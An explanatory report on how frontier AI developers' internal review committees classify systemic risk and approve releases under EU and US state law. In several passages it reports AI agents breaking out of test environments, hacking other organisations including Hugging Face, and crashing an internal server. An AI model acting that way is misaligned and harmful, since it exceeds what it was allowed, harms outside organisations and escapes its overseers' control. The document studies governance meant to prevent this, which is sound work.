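# Internal governance committees at frontier AI developers: how they classify systemic risk and approve compliance decisions

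## What these committees are and why developers have them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Several of these companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have internal review committees that examine evidence of severe risk from a new model, such as the risk that it could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Committee members judge how dangerous the model is and whether its safeguards (filters, monitoring, limits on access, and protection of the model's files) are good enough for the company to release it.

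In early 2025, after testing deep research, an agent that browses the web and writes long reports, OpenAI concluded that without safeguards such models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this conclusion in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 2 of OpenAI's safety rules, published that April, classes a model as "High" for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help with a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, so whether that requirement applies depends on whether "on the cusp" meets the threshold. More testing can reduce the uncertainty, but at some point a person has to decide whether the model is High.

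Companies spread that decision over three levels. A staff committee, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, reviews the test results and safeguard plans and makes a recommendation. Executives then decide. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the company's safety rules, must both give final approval. A committee of directors, such as the Safety and Security Committee on OpenAI's board, oversees management's decisions. Each level has a weakness that the others should offset. Staff understand the tests but report to the people who want to ship the product. Executives have the authority to decide but also have revenue targets to meet. Directors can be independent of both groups, but they mostly see what management brings them.

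These committees all work from a safety framework, the company's written rules for assessing severe risks, limiting them and deciding whether to proceed. A typical framework centers on risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability that the company defines beforehand. Each tier has safeguards that must be in place once a model reaches it. METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. All twelve made some provision for accountability, meaning oversight of whether the company follows its own rules. Nine set conditions for halting a deployment and eight for halting development, while Cohere's set neither.

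Most of the thresholds are qualitative. Microsoft deliberately chose them, reasoning that the science of assessing these risks is young and rules need some flexibility. OpenAI's thresholds depend on whether a model provides "meaningful" help, and Anthropic's on whether it can "significantly help" someone with basic technical training. xAI and Magic rely much more on benchmark scores. The looser the wording, the more a model's classification depends on the people who apply it, which is the clearest reason to have a committee.

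### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023. Anthropic adopted the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI published a draft of its Preparedness Framework in December. No law required either framework. At a government summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more made the same promise later. At the end of 2025, METR could find frameworks from only twelve companies, so at least eight of the twenty had not published one.

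Undefined risk limits were another problem. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2025), reported that acceptable levels of risk appeared to be "almost universally undefined" across the industry. A company could therefore decide how much risk to accept just when it wanted to launch, and CSET thought it easy to see how commercial interests might prevail. Anthropic gave a related reason for endorsing California's legislation, which was that companies cannot quietly drop good practices required by law when their models become more capable or competition increases.

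### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". Article 3 of the Act defines this as risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The word "specific" does real work here, since it leaves out harms that any older model could cause just as well. (The Act also presumes high-impact capabilities above a certain amount of training computation.)

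Under Article 55, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. The article does not mention a committee. The organisational detail relevant to a review committee is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

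A company that signs the chapter must have a framework that describes, among other things, how it allocates responsibility for systemic risk. Commitment 8 then calls for oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance roles, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) summarises it; assurance means a check by people who did not do the work. The company must always assess four risks:

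- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

For each systemic risk it identifies, a developer must define measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It must then judge, with a safety margin for error, whether the risks are acceptable, and go ahead only if they are. That recorded judgment, called the acceptance determination, is a committee's main product for European purposes.

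The Code lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. As CSET explains, the protection comes from requiring companies to decide beforehand, so that nobody can change the level just before a launch. This protection is limited, because a company may still revise its framework between launches if it logs what it changed and why.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission describes it as guidance that creates no new obligations, and a company may prove its compliance with the Act in other ways. Companies still have good reasons to sign. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate means of showing compliance, and the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to it. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will treat adherence to the Code as compliance with the law. The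 Commission more modestly calls the Code a way to "demonstrate compliance". A committee would be wise to rely on the Commission's wording, because signing proves little if the company has not done what the Code describes.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta had not signed as of July, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Act still applies to Meta, which has to show that it complies without relying on the Code. Many of the 21 signatories are small firms that the safety chapter will probably never apply to. The experts who led the chapter's drafting assumed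 that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could not impose fines, and it promised to treat signatories who fell short as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations and order a company to reduce a risk, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

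The first formal cases may be close. In December 2026 Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, after their agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Officially, the Commission had only requested information. The Act exempts research, and the hacks happened during testing, but Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the Commission takes that view, a committee that reviews models only just before release would be reviewing them too late.

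### What American states require

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than the European concept of systemic risk. New York's law has a very similar definition, quoted in Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The risk must be foreseeable and material, and a single incident must cause death or serious injury to more than fifty people or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft without human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. Large-scale manipulation of voters could be a systemic risk under EU rules but fall outside California's definition.

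SB 53's main governance duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes the company's risk thresholds, how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy, and the internal governance practices that ensure these processes are carried out. A developer that breaks its own published rules therefore now breaks the law, and California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

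That gives companies a reason to be careful about what they publish. Anthropic has split its rules into a Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 and other regulation, and a Responsible Scaling Policy, which remains voluntary and may go further than the law. The split lets a company keep ambitious commitments without legal exposure for every one of them. A committee also has to know which document it is applying, because a regulator can enforce only one.

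Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its final, amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to maintain a public framework that covers deployment decisions, outside evaluation and internal governance, and review it every year. They will also have to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The state has opened its registration portal, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the same time and adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

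The federal government could still override all three. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against one attempt to do so in July 2025, and another, through the 2026 defence bill, also failed (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that led the Justice Department to form a task force for suing states over their AI laws. Neither the order nor the task force displaces a state law by itself (Mondaq, *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force*). In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law, but that law concerns algorithmic discrimination, not frontier safety.

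Congress is the likelier route to displacing state laws. A bipartisan draft of June 2026 would suspend for three years state laws on how companies build models. Its companion, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would replace them with federal duties. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of one sponsor, Representative Lori Trahan, said the California, New York and Illinois safety laws would be "federalized". By mid-September neither bill had reached the House floor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats have since won both chambers and that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Even the July version would have required developers to write plans for severe risks and submit to outside review. It would therefore be unwise for a committee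 to stop preparing for New York's law in the hope that Congress will displace it.

### Committees with a similar name

Banks, hospitals and retailers increasingly have "AI governance committees" too, but these do a different job. They decide, for example, whether employees may put customer records into another firm's chatbot, or whether a vendor's hiring tool treats applicants fairly. Colorado's legislature passed its law, now in dispute, to address decisions like these. According to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026), the law would require companies that use high-risk AI systems to adopt risk-management policies and carry out yearly impact assessments. The frontier laws mostly don't apply to such companies. Under the RAISE Act, buying an ordinary AI application does not make a business a developer.

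A frontier developer may well have both a purchasing committee and a review committee, so an outsider who asks to see its "AI governance" papers can easily get the wrong set. The quickest way to tell the committees apart is to ask what each can refuse. A purchasing committee can refuse a tool, which the vendor will still sell to other customers. A review committee considers a model that nobody outside the company has yet, and if the executives accept its refusal, nobody outside will get the model.

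## Choosing the committee's members and powers

A company that sets up a review committee has to decide who appoints the members, whether their conclusions are binding, who can overrule them, whether directors can stop a release, and what to record. OpenAI's choices are the easiest to study because it has published its procedure and two state attorneys general negotiated part of the arrangement in 2025.

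### OpenAI's advisory group

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. Under Appendix B of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the chief executive or a person he designates appoints the chair and members, and may reappoint members after their one-year terms. OpenAI expects the position of chair to rotate. The chair makes any final decision the group needs.

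For every launch the framework covers, the group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model needs safeguards, a second report on those. It assesses the dangerous capabilities and the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, and sends leadership a recommendation with its reasons. Leadership then makes the go/no-go decision and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI states "for the avoidance of doubt" that leadership can also decide without the group, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so members can't delay a launch by withholding their advice.

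The group settles some questions itself. It approves the threat models, which are OpenAI's accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm. When staff can't tell whether the framework covers a model, the group makes the final decision. It can also ask for expensive follow-up work, such as laboratory studies, before it classifies a model. These powers matter because an executive who dislikes a High classification and the safeguards that come with it has to reject a written finding by people he appointed.

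The April 2025 text appears to be the newest version OpenAI has published. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company said on 18 August it was rewriting the framework. By then, OpenAI had found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Appendix B still applies in the meantime. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in May 2026 to satisfy California and EU law, refers readers to that appendix for details of who governs deployment.

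OpenAI has since described the group's role more loosely. Under Appendix B, the group reviews every covered deployment. In its 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk*, however, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The post does not amend the framework, but if the rewritten framework adopts "may", the review will become optional.

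The group also depends on other staff to produce the reports it reads. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which evaluated models for severe risk, and had moved senior people to other teams. OpenAI denied this to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. If the team did shrink, the advisory group would keep its formal powers but have less evidence to guide how it uses them.

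### Directors who can stop a release

Sam Altman, the chief executive, left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which until then could only make recommendations, would supervise safety evaluations and be able to delay a launch until the company dealt with its concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run US Cyber Command, and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

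The committee's legal position changed in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the reorganisation, and OpenAI made commitments about the committee in return for their not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones:

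- The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- It can require safeguards, or halt a release altogether, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- Its members may consider only OpenAI's mission in these decisions, and must leave the financial interests of shareholders aside. The same rule binds the company's directors on safety and security.
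- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board and not on the company's, but may attend all the company's board and committee meetings as an observer.
- The nonprofit must tell the Attorney General in advance of any material change to the committee's authority.

The power to halt a release that satisfies the thresholds is the most useful of these. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025, so a model that was very good at manipulating voters would not cross a threshold for that ability. The directors could still stop its release. Their power is also harder to remove than anything in the framework, because OpenAI can rewrite the framework by itself. Ending the memorandum takes the written consent of both sides, and the San Francisco Superior Court would hear any dispute about it.

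Kolter described the power more mildly. He told Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", but declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings are confidential. He later testified in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that criticised the restructuring, quotes this testimony in an otherwise sceptical report. The testimony is good evidence that the directors use their power, but it doesn't show which models they delayed, for how long, or how management would respond if a request made it miss an important launch.

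Outsiders also don't know exactly how far the approval right reaches. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has published neither the contract that creates the right nor an explanation of what counts as a "safety and security" matter. The right's scope took on practical importance in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The memorandum covers development as well as deployment, so the committee could presumably have stepped in. It is not public whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments.

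In an announcement online by early September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer, which helps with the committee's earlier lack of independence from the company. In 2025, the three members serving with Kolter also sat on the company's board, so only Kolter owed duties to the nonprofit alone.

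OpenAI had promised both states that within a year a second director would sit only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain complained that ten months had passed without one, and that two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sat on both boards and ran companies that were significant OpenAI customers. Christiano's appointment seems to meet the Delaware version of the promise. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes that version as two directors, including the committee's chair, who do not serve on the company's board. The California text specifies a "current" nonprofit director, and Christiano was not one when the parties signed it. A strict reader could object on that ground, though the appointment surely meets the clause's purpose.

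Limited time and staff are the more serious problem. All the committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Under the memorandum, however, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the nonprofit's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. So if Kolter's committee has no analysts of its own, the board could insist on some.

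The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides OpenAI's models in the EU, oversee systemic risk there. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to both them and the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not specify in the framework whether the subsidiary's directors can halt a release, so a European regulator who wants to know who can stop a model would have to ask about both bodies.

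### Anthropic's two approvals and its trust

Anthropic requires approval from both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, so no committee makes the decision. The company informs its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer can block approval by refusing, which OpenAI's advisers cannot do.

How much that matters depends on how free the officer is to refuse. The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders of the company. Co-founders are hard to intimidate, but they also have a large personal stake in the company and have spent years making decisions alongside the chief executive, which makes it harder for them to refuse.

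Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trustees elect a majority of the board but do not approve models, and they may not directly hold company stock. If they thought management was reckless, they would have to change the directors, who could then overrule or replace the chief executive. That would probably take longer than a launch, so the trust is much better suited to changing who runs Anthropic than to stopping a particular release.

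Anthropic's 26 October 2026 filing to go public keeps the trust and adds another layer of control, which Fortune described that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven co-founders hold, through their own company, a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything apart from the trust's board seats. Each has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing that vote. The arrangement ends if the holding company has fewer than three of the founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

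Public investors will therefore be unable to vote the management out, whether they want faster launches or less risk. The trust is then the main check on the founders from outside management. To judge Anthropic, an outsider would need to know who can amend the trust's power, what majority that requires, and whether the founders' 50.1 per cent counts towards it.

### Google's councils

Google divides the work among several bodies. A Launch Review forum considers models before release. At Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, advises on extreme risks from future systems. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. The AGI Futures Council includes directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

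Google's published safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework, have been less definite about who approves what. In the February 2025 version, Google named the Responsibility and Safety Council, the AGI Safety Council and a compliance council from its trust and safety department as examples of bodies that could approve the response plan for a model that reached a warning threshold. Google did not name the Launch Review forum or the AGI Futures Council. It has revised the framework since, so the 2025 list may be out of date.

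Even in 2025, Google's rules named the three councils only as examples, so Google could have sent a plan to any one of them and complied. That flexibility is convenient for a company with many products, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the right people reviewed a model. They would need to ask Google which body approved a particular plan and whether any Alphabet director saw it.

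### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Four other developers give executives the central role. The table is based on the frameworks they published in 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so the current text may differ from the table.

| Company | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it | The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | No separate body named |
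| Amazon | The evaluation team, which reports to the senior vice president for the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel | Senior leadership | No separate body named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other fields as needed | A leadership team | No separate body named |
| xAI | A "risk owner" for each area of risk | Not specified | Not specified |

A company's directors can overrule or dismiss its executives, but none of these frameworks gives directors a role in individual releases. Amazon separates the roles most, because its chief security officer and its lawyers receive the same report as the head of model development. xAI's framework makes risk owners responsible for reducing risks but doesn't specify whether they can block a launch.

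### Should the committee advise or decide?

A sceptic would say that the Safety Advisory Group cannot restrain OpenAI's chief executive. He appoints its members, decides each year whether they stay, and may overrule them or go ahead without them. OpenAI also asks the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk, which gives members little encouragement to propose a long delay.

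Appendix B gives the group no power to stop a launch that the chief executive wants. The group's written advice can still make a bad decision harder, because a chief executive who rejected the advice would have to expect staff to find out. OpenAI promises to record the group's decision and reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the recommendation, with some limits for highly sensitive material.

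Staff who object can cause a great deal of trouble. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI, his former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Lawmakers from both parties responded. Four days after his posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for development to slow down, and Altman agreed the same day, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Directors can use the advisers' record too, since the Safety and Security Committee may demand reports and the board may reverse a decision. The European Commission can also demand documents. The advisers' influence comes mostly from these staff, directors and regulators.

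One argument for leaving the decision with executives is that they are easier to hold accountable. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, and a court can question him about what he knew. If a dozen staff members held a binding vote, each could blame the others. Executives also control the engineers and computing power needed to make a release safer, whereas a committee can only block it.

Executives sometimes refuse too. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of what users had authorised. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributes the decision to the company and mentions no committee. The decision shows that managers can stop a model, but it is weaker evidence that they would do so under pressure to ship, because it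 followed a summer of escapes and hacks, when another incident would have been very damaging to OpenAI.

The power to appoint the staff committee's members probably matters more than whether its vote is binding. If the chief executive still chose the members every year, he could choose agreeable ones, and a binding vote would give him more reason to. Kolter's committee has delayed models with what he calls requests, and its members did not owe their seats to the chief executive alone.

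This favours an advisory group of staff beneath directors who can say no, which is roughly what OpenAI has. However, Appendix B does not require leadership to write down why it rejected a recommendation. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasoning for major deployments, and under the Frontier Governance Framework it documents why it considers a model's systemic risks acceptable. But a thorough justification for releasing a model can still omit that the advisers opposed it. A committee drafting its own rules should ask for written reasons whenever an executive departs from its advice, with a copy to the directors.

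A committee can't advise on or veto a decision that never reaches it. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by its agents to an evaluation on 27 June 2026 and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. A committee that met only to approve launches would have had no say in these testing decisions. The committee's charter should therefore cover restarting a test after an incident and name the person who must bring the matter to the committee.

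### One officer or a group

Anthropic's single officer and OpenAI's group are fairly similar on paper. The group's chair makes its final decisions, so the chair could apparently send leadership a recommendation that most members oppose.

The bigger difference is that a model cannot proceed if Anthropic's officer and chief executive disagree, because it needs both approvals, while OpenAI's chief executive can overrule the advisers. Someone designing a committee should decide how to resolve disagreements before debating its size, because even one person has real leverage if disagreement means delay.

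With a single officer, everyone knows whom to ask, urgent decisions don't have to wait for a meeting, and the officer can't hide behind a majority. But hardly anyone knows enough about virology, computer security and the behaviour of AI agents to spot a badly designed test in all three. One person is also easier to persuade or wear down than a group. A committee brings more knowledge, but it decides more slowly, and each member may be tempted to assume that somebody else has checked.

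A named chair working with a group of specialists offers most of the benefits of both individual and group decision-making, provided that specialists can record dissents and that those dissents are passed up with the recommendation. OpenAI's framework has the chair and the specialists but makes no express provision for dissents. It does have a fast track for urgent cases, in which the group processes a report quickly and the chair coordinates an immediate response with leadership, so a group can still have someone to contact in an emergency.

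### Insiders or independents

Committee members who work for the company know its weak points, such as which evaluation the team ran in a hurry and which safeguard has never worked properly. They also depend on the company for their salary, their shares and their next job. Outsiders can object at less risk to themselves, but they are less likely to know about these problems.

Outsiders with enough expertise and no conflicts are hard to find in such a small field. Christiano, for example, is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says that in that role he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. His appointment gives OpenAI an unusually well-qualified director but deprives the government of his help with the work he knows best.

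As an independent chair, Kolter must receive everything regularly shared with the company's board, and any additional safety information the board gets. This right is generous, but it doesn't help with problems the board hasn't heard about either. It would not have helped in the July incident, when OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

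Companies have begun trying to embed outside evaluators. Amodei said in September that Anthropic would embed third-party evaluators to report incidents and track its safety practices. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and later spoke of "employee-like access". In November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would become "embedded assessors", but their access is much narrower than Altman's phrase suggested. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

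Apollo Research, one of the four, says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. That reply is fair for a programme a few days old. But an employee with a concern may not want the company to know about the contact, so this rule matters more than access to any particular tool.

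The practical choice for a review committee is to mix insiders, who do the analysis, with outsiders, who can contact them directly. OpenAI's advisers are already allowed to seek independent expert opinions on the evidence they receive, but they are not required to. Making this mandatory for any model near a new risk tier would be a modest change and would give part-time directors a second view to compare with management's.

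### What to record, and who may read it

OpenAI's employees may request a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards. For major deployments, OpenAI publishes the scope of the testing, the evaluations for each category of risk and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. If a model is beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also publishes information about its safeguards.

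The Safety and Security Committee's proceedings are confidential, and the public learned of its two formal delays only through a lawsuit. There are decent reasons for confidentiality, since minutes may describe a dangerous capability or an unpatched weakness, and directors speak more freely when they don't expect publication. But these reasons don't justify hiding how many times a committee has asked for a delay. The number wouldn't help an attacker, and it would let outsiders distinguish an active committee from an inactive one.

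The California memorandum requires the company to report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards its mission, and that report is a natural place to publish this information. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to use the first report to state when and how the committee has delayed models or required safeguards, and what staff and money the committee has. Publishing delays might lead a committee to start asking for small ones to look vigilant. A short description of what changed during each delay would make that harder.

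The company's internal record should let a director who missed the meeting reconstruct the decision. It should include the exact version of the model and of each report, the recommendation, any dissents, the executive's decision with reasons, and the conditions under which the committee wants to see the model again. The committee should write its part before it learns what the executives have decided, because a recommendation drafted afterwards is likely to agree with them.

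## Dividing duties with compliance officers and security leaders

Besides capability test results, a review committee needs to know whether thieves could copy the model's files, which laws apply to a release, and whether staff followed the company's own rules. The chief information security officer, who protects the company's systems, knows how secure the files are. The compliance officer, who makes sure the company meets its legal duties and follows its own rules, should know the rest. If nobody writes down who is responsible for each question, members can easily mistake a lawyer's sign-off for a safety judgment.

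### Four duties in the European Code

Measure 8.1 in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) is a detailed public template for dividing this work. It lists four duties that a company must spread across its directors, executives, operational teams and any auditors it has. It also describes an arrangement under which a company is presumed to comply with the measure.

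| Duty | Work involved | Holder under the presumed-sufficient arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk | A specific committee of non-executive directors, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitable independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or product development, with lower-level duties for their operational managers |
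| Support and monitoring | Helping the owners, checking their work and carrying out risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development |
| Assurance | Checking on the directors' behalf that the whole system is adequate | A chief audit executive, head of internal audit or sub-committee, with an internal audit team and outside checks as appropriate |

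A company may divide the duties differently, but it then loses the presumption and must show that its own division works. Smaller companies may give the oversight duty to one director, and their directors can provide assurance themselves by periodically assessing the system.

The most important condition is that the executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also be responsible for research, product development or any other core activity that may produce systemic risk. Otherwise, a head of research could decide how much testing a model needs and then take the credit for shipping it on time. The executives who run research and products must own the risk, because they control the engineers.

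The Code's separation rule covers only one layer of the company. The monitoring executive may still report to a chief executive who wants the launch, and the staff who run the tests may still sit inside the research department. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) addresses the testing staff by recommending that companies manage development and testing separately. Under the Code's rule alone, an independent executive could still be relying on reports from testers whose manager wants to release the model.

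Control over computing power can also undermine the separation. Under Measure 8.2, directors and executives must oversee whether the people with these duties have enough staff, money, information and computing resources. Testing a frontier model uses the same chips that researchers want for training the next one, so a monitoring executive who has to ask the head of research for chips is not very independent, even if their roles are formally separate.

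### The three lines model and its critics

The Code's division closely resembles the "three lines of defence", a model that banks and auditors have used for about two decades. The managers who run the business and take its risks are the first line. Risk and compliance specialists are the second, and they help and challenge those managers. Internal auditors are the third, and they check the work of the first two lines and report to the directors, who oversee all three.

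The origin of the three lines of defence model is uncertain. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, traces its first explicit mention to about 2003 and its popularity to the financial crisis of 2007–2008, after which regulators began recommending it. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75 per cent of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no sign in 2022 that the big technology companies or the smaller AI laboratories had adopted it, although the big companies did have internal auditors.

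The three lines of defense model is widely used, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The research he did find concerns only internal audit. In one survey covering 37 multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though managers' perceptions are a weak measure of risk. Schuett concludes that companies should worry less about whether the model works in general than about how to set it up well.

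In a 2015 critique of the three lines of defence model, summarised by Schuett, Arndorfer and Minto argued that banks rewarded risk-takers for profit, that risk specialists were too close to the people they monitored and often knew too little to challenge them, and that the quality of internal audit depended on the individual auditors. Other critics object that several layers of checking create a false sense of security, because each layer can assume that another has caught the problem. Risk specialists may also fail to notice that they see only what the business chooses to show them.

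Independence and expertise are harder to combine at a frontier developer than at a bank. The people who can tell whether someone ran a biology evaluation properly are mostly researchers, and many of them work for the head of research. A risk chief hired from a bank would be independent but couldn't interpret the test results. It would probably be better to move some researchers permanently under the monitoring executive and give them access to the test logs and the model, so that they don't depend on a summary.

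Schuett advised companies against giving the monitoring duty to their existing safety, ethics or policy teams, which he thought rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. OpenAI has done roughly the opposite by relying on its safety leaders and the Safety Advisory Group. That is defensible because these people understand the tests, but the company should write the duty into their job descriptions and judge their performance on it.

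### How the duties fit real posts

Proposals to change OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 can come from the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs the process and determines which updates are necessary. Schuett groups lawyers who only advise with the monitors, but says lawyers who make decisions share responsibility for the result, and OpenAI's lawyers do more than advise here. If the advisory group proposes a stricter rule, lawyers trained to ask what the law requires will manage the proposal.

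OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, whose board holds the oversight duty in the EU, is also responsible for compliance with the Code. A different company, OpenAI OpCo, is responsible for compliance with California's law. OpenAI's public summary of its framework does not name the executives who own systemic risk, the one who monitors it or anyone who provides assurance, so outsiders can't use it to check whether OpenAI follows the separation rule. The full version, which OpenAI must show the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may name them.

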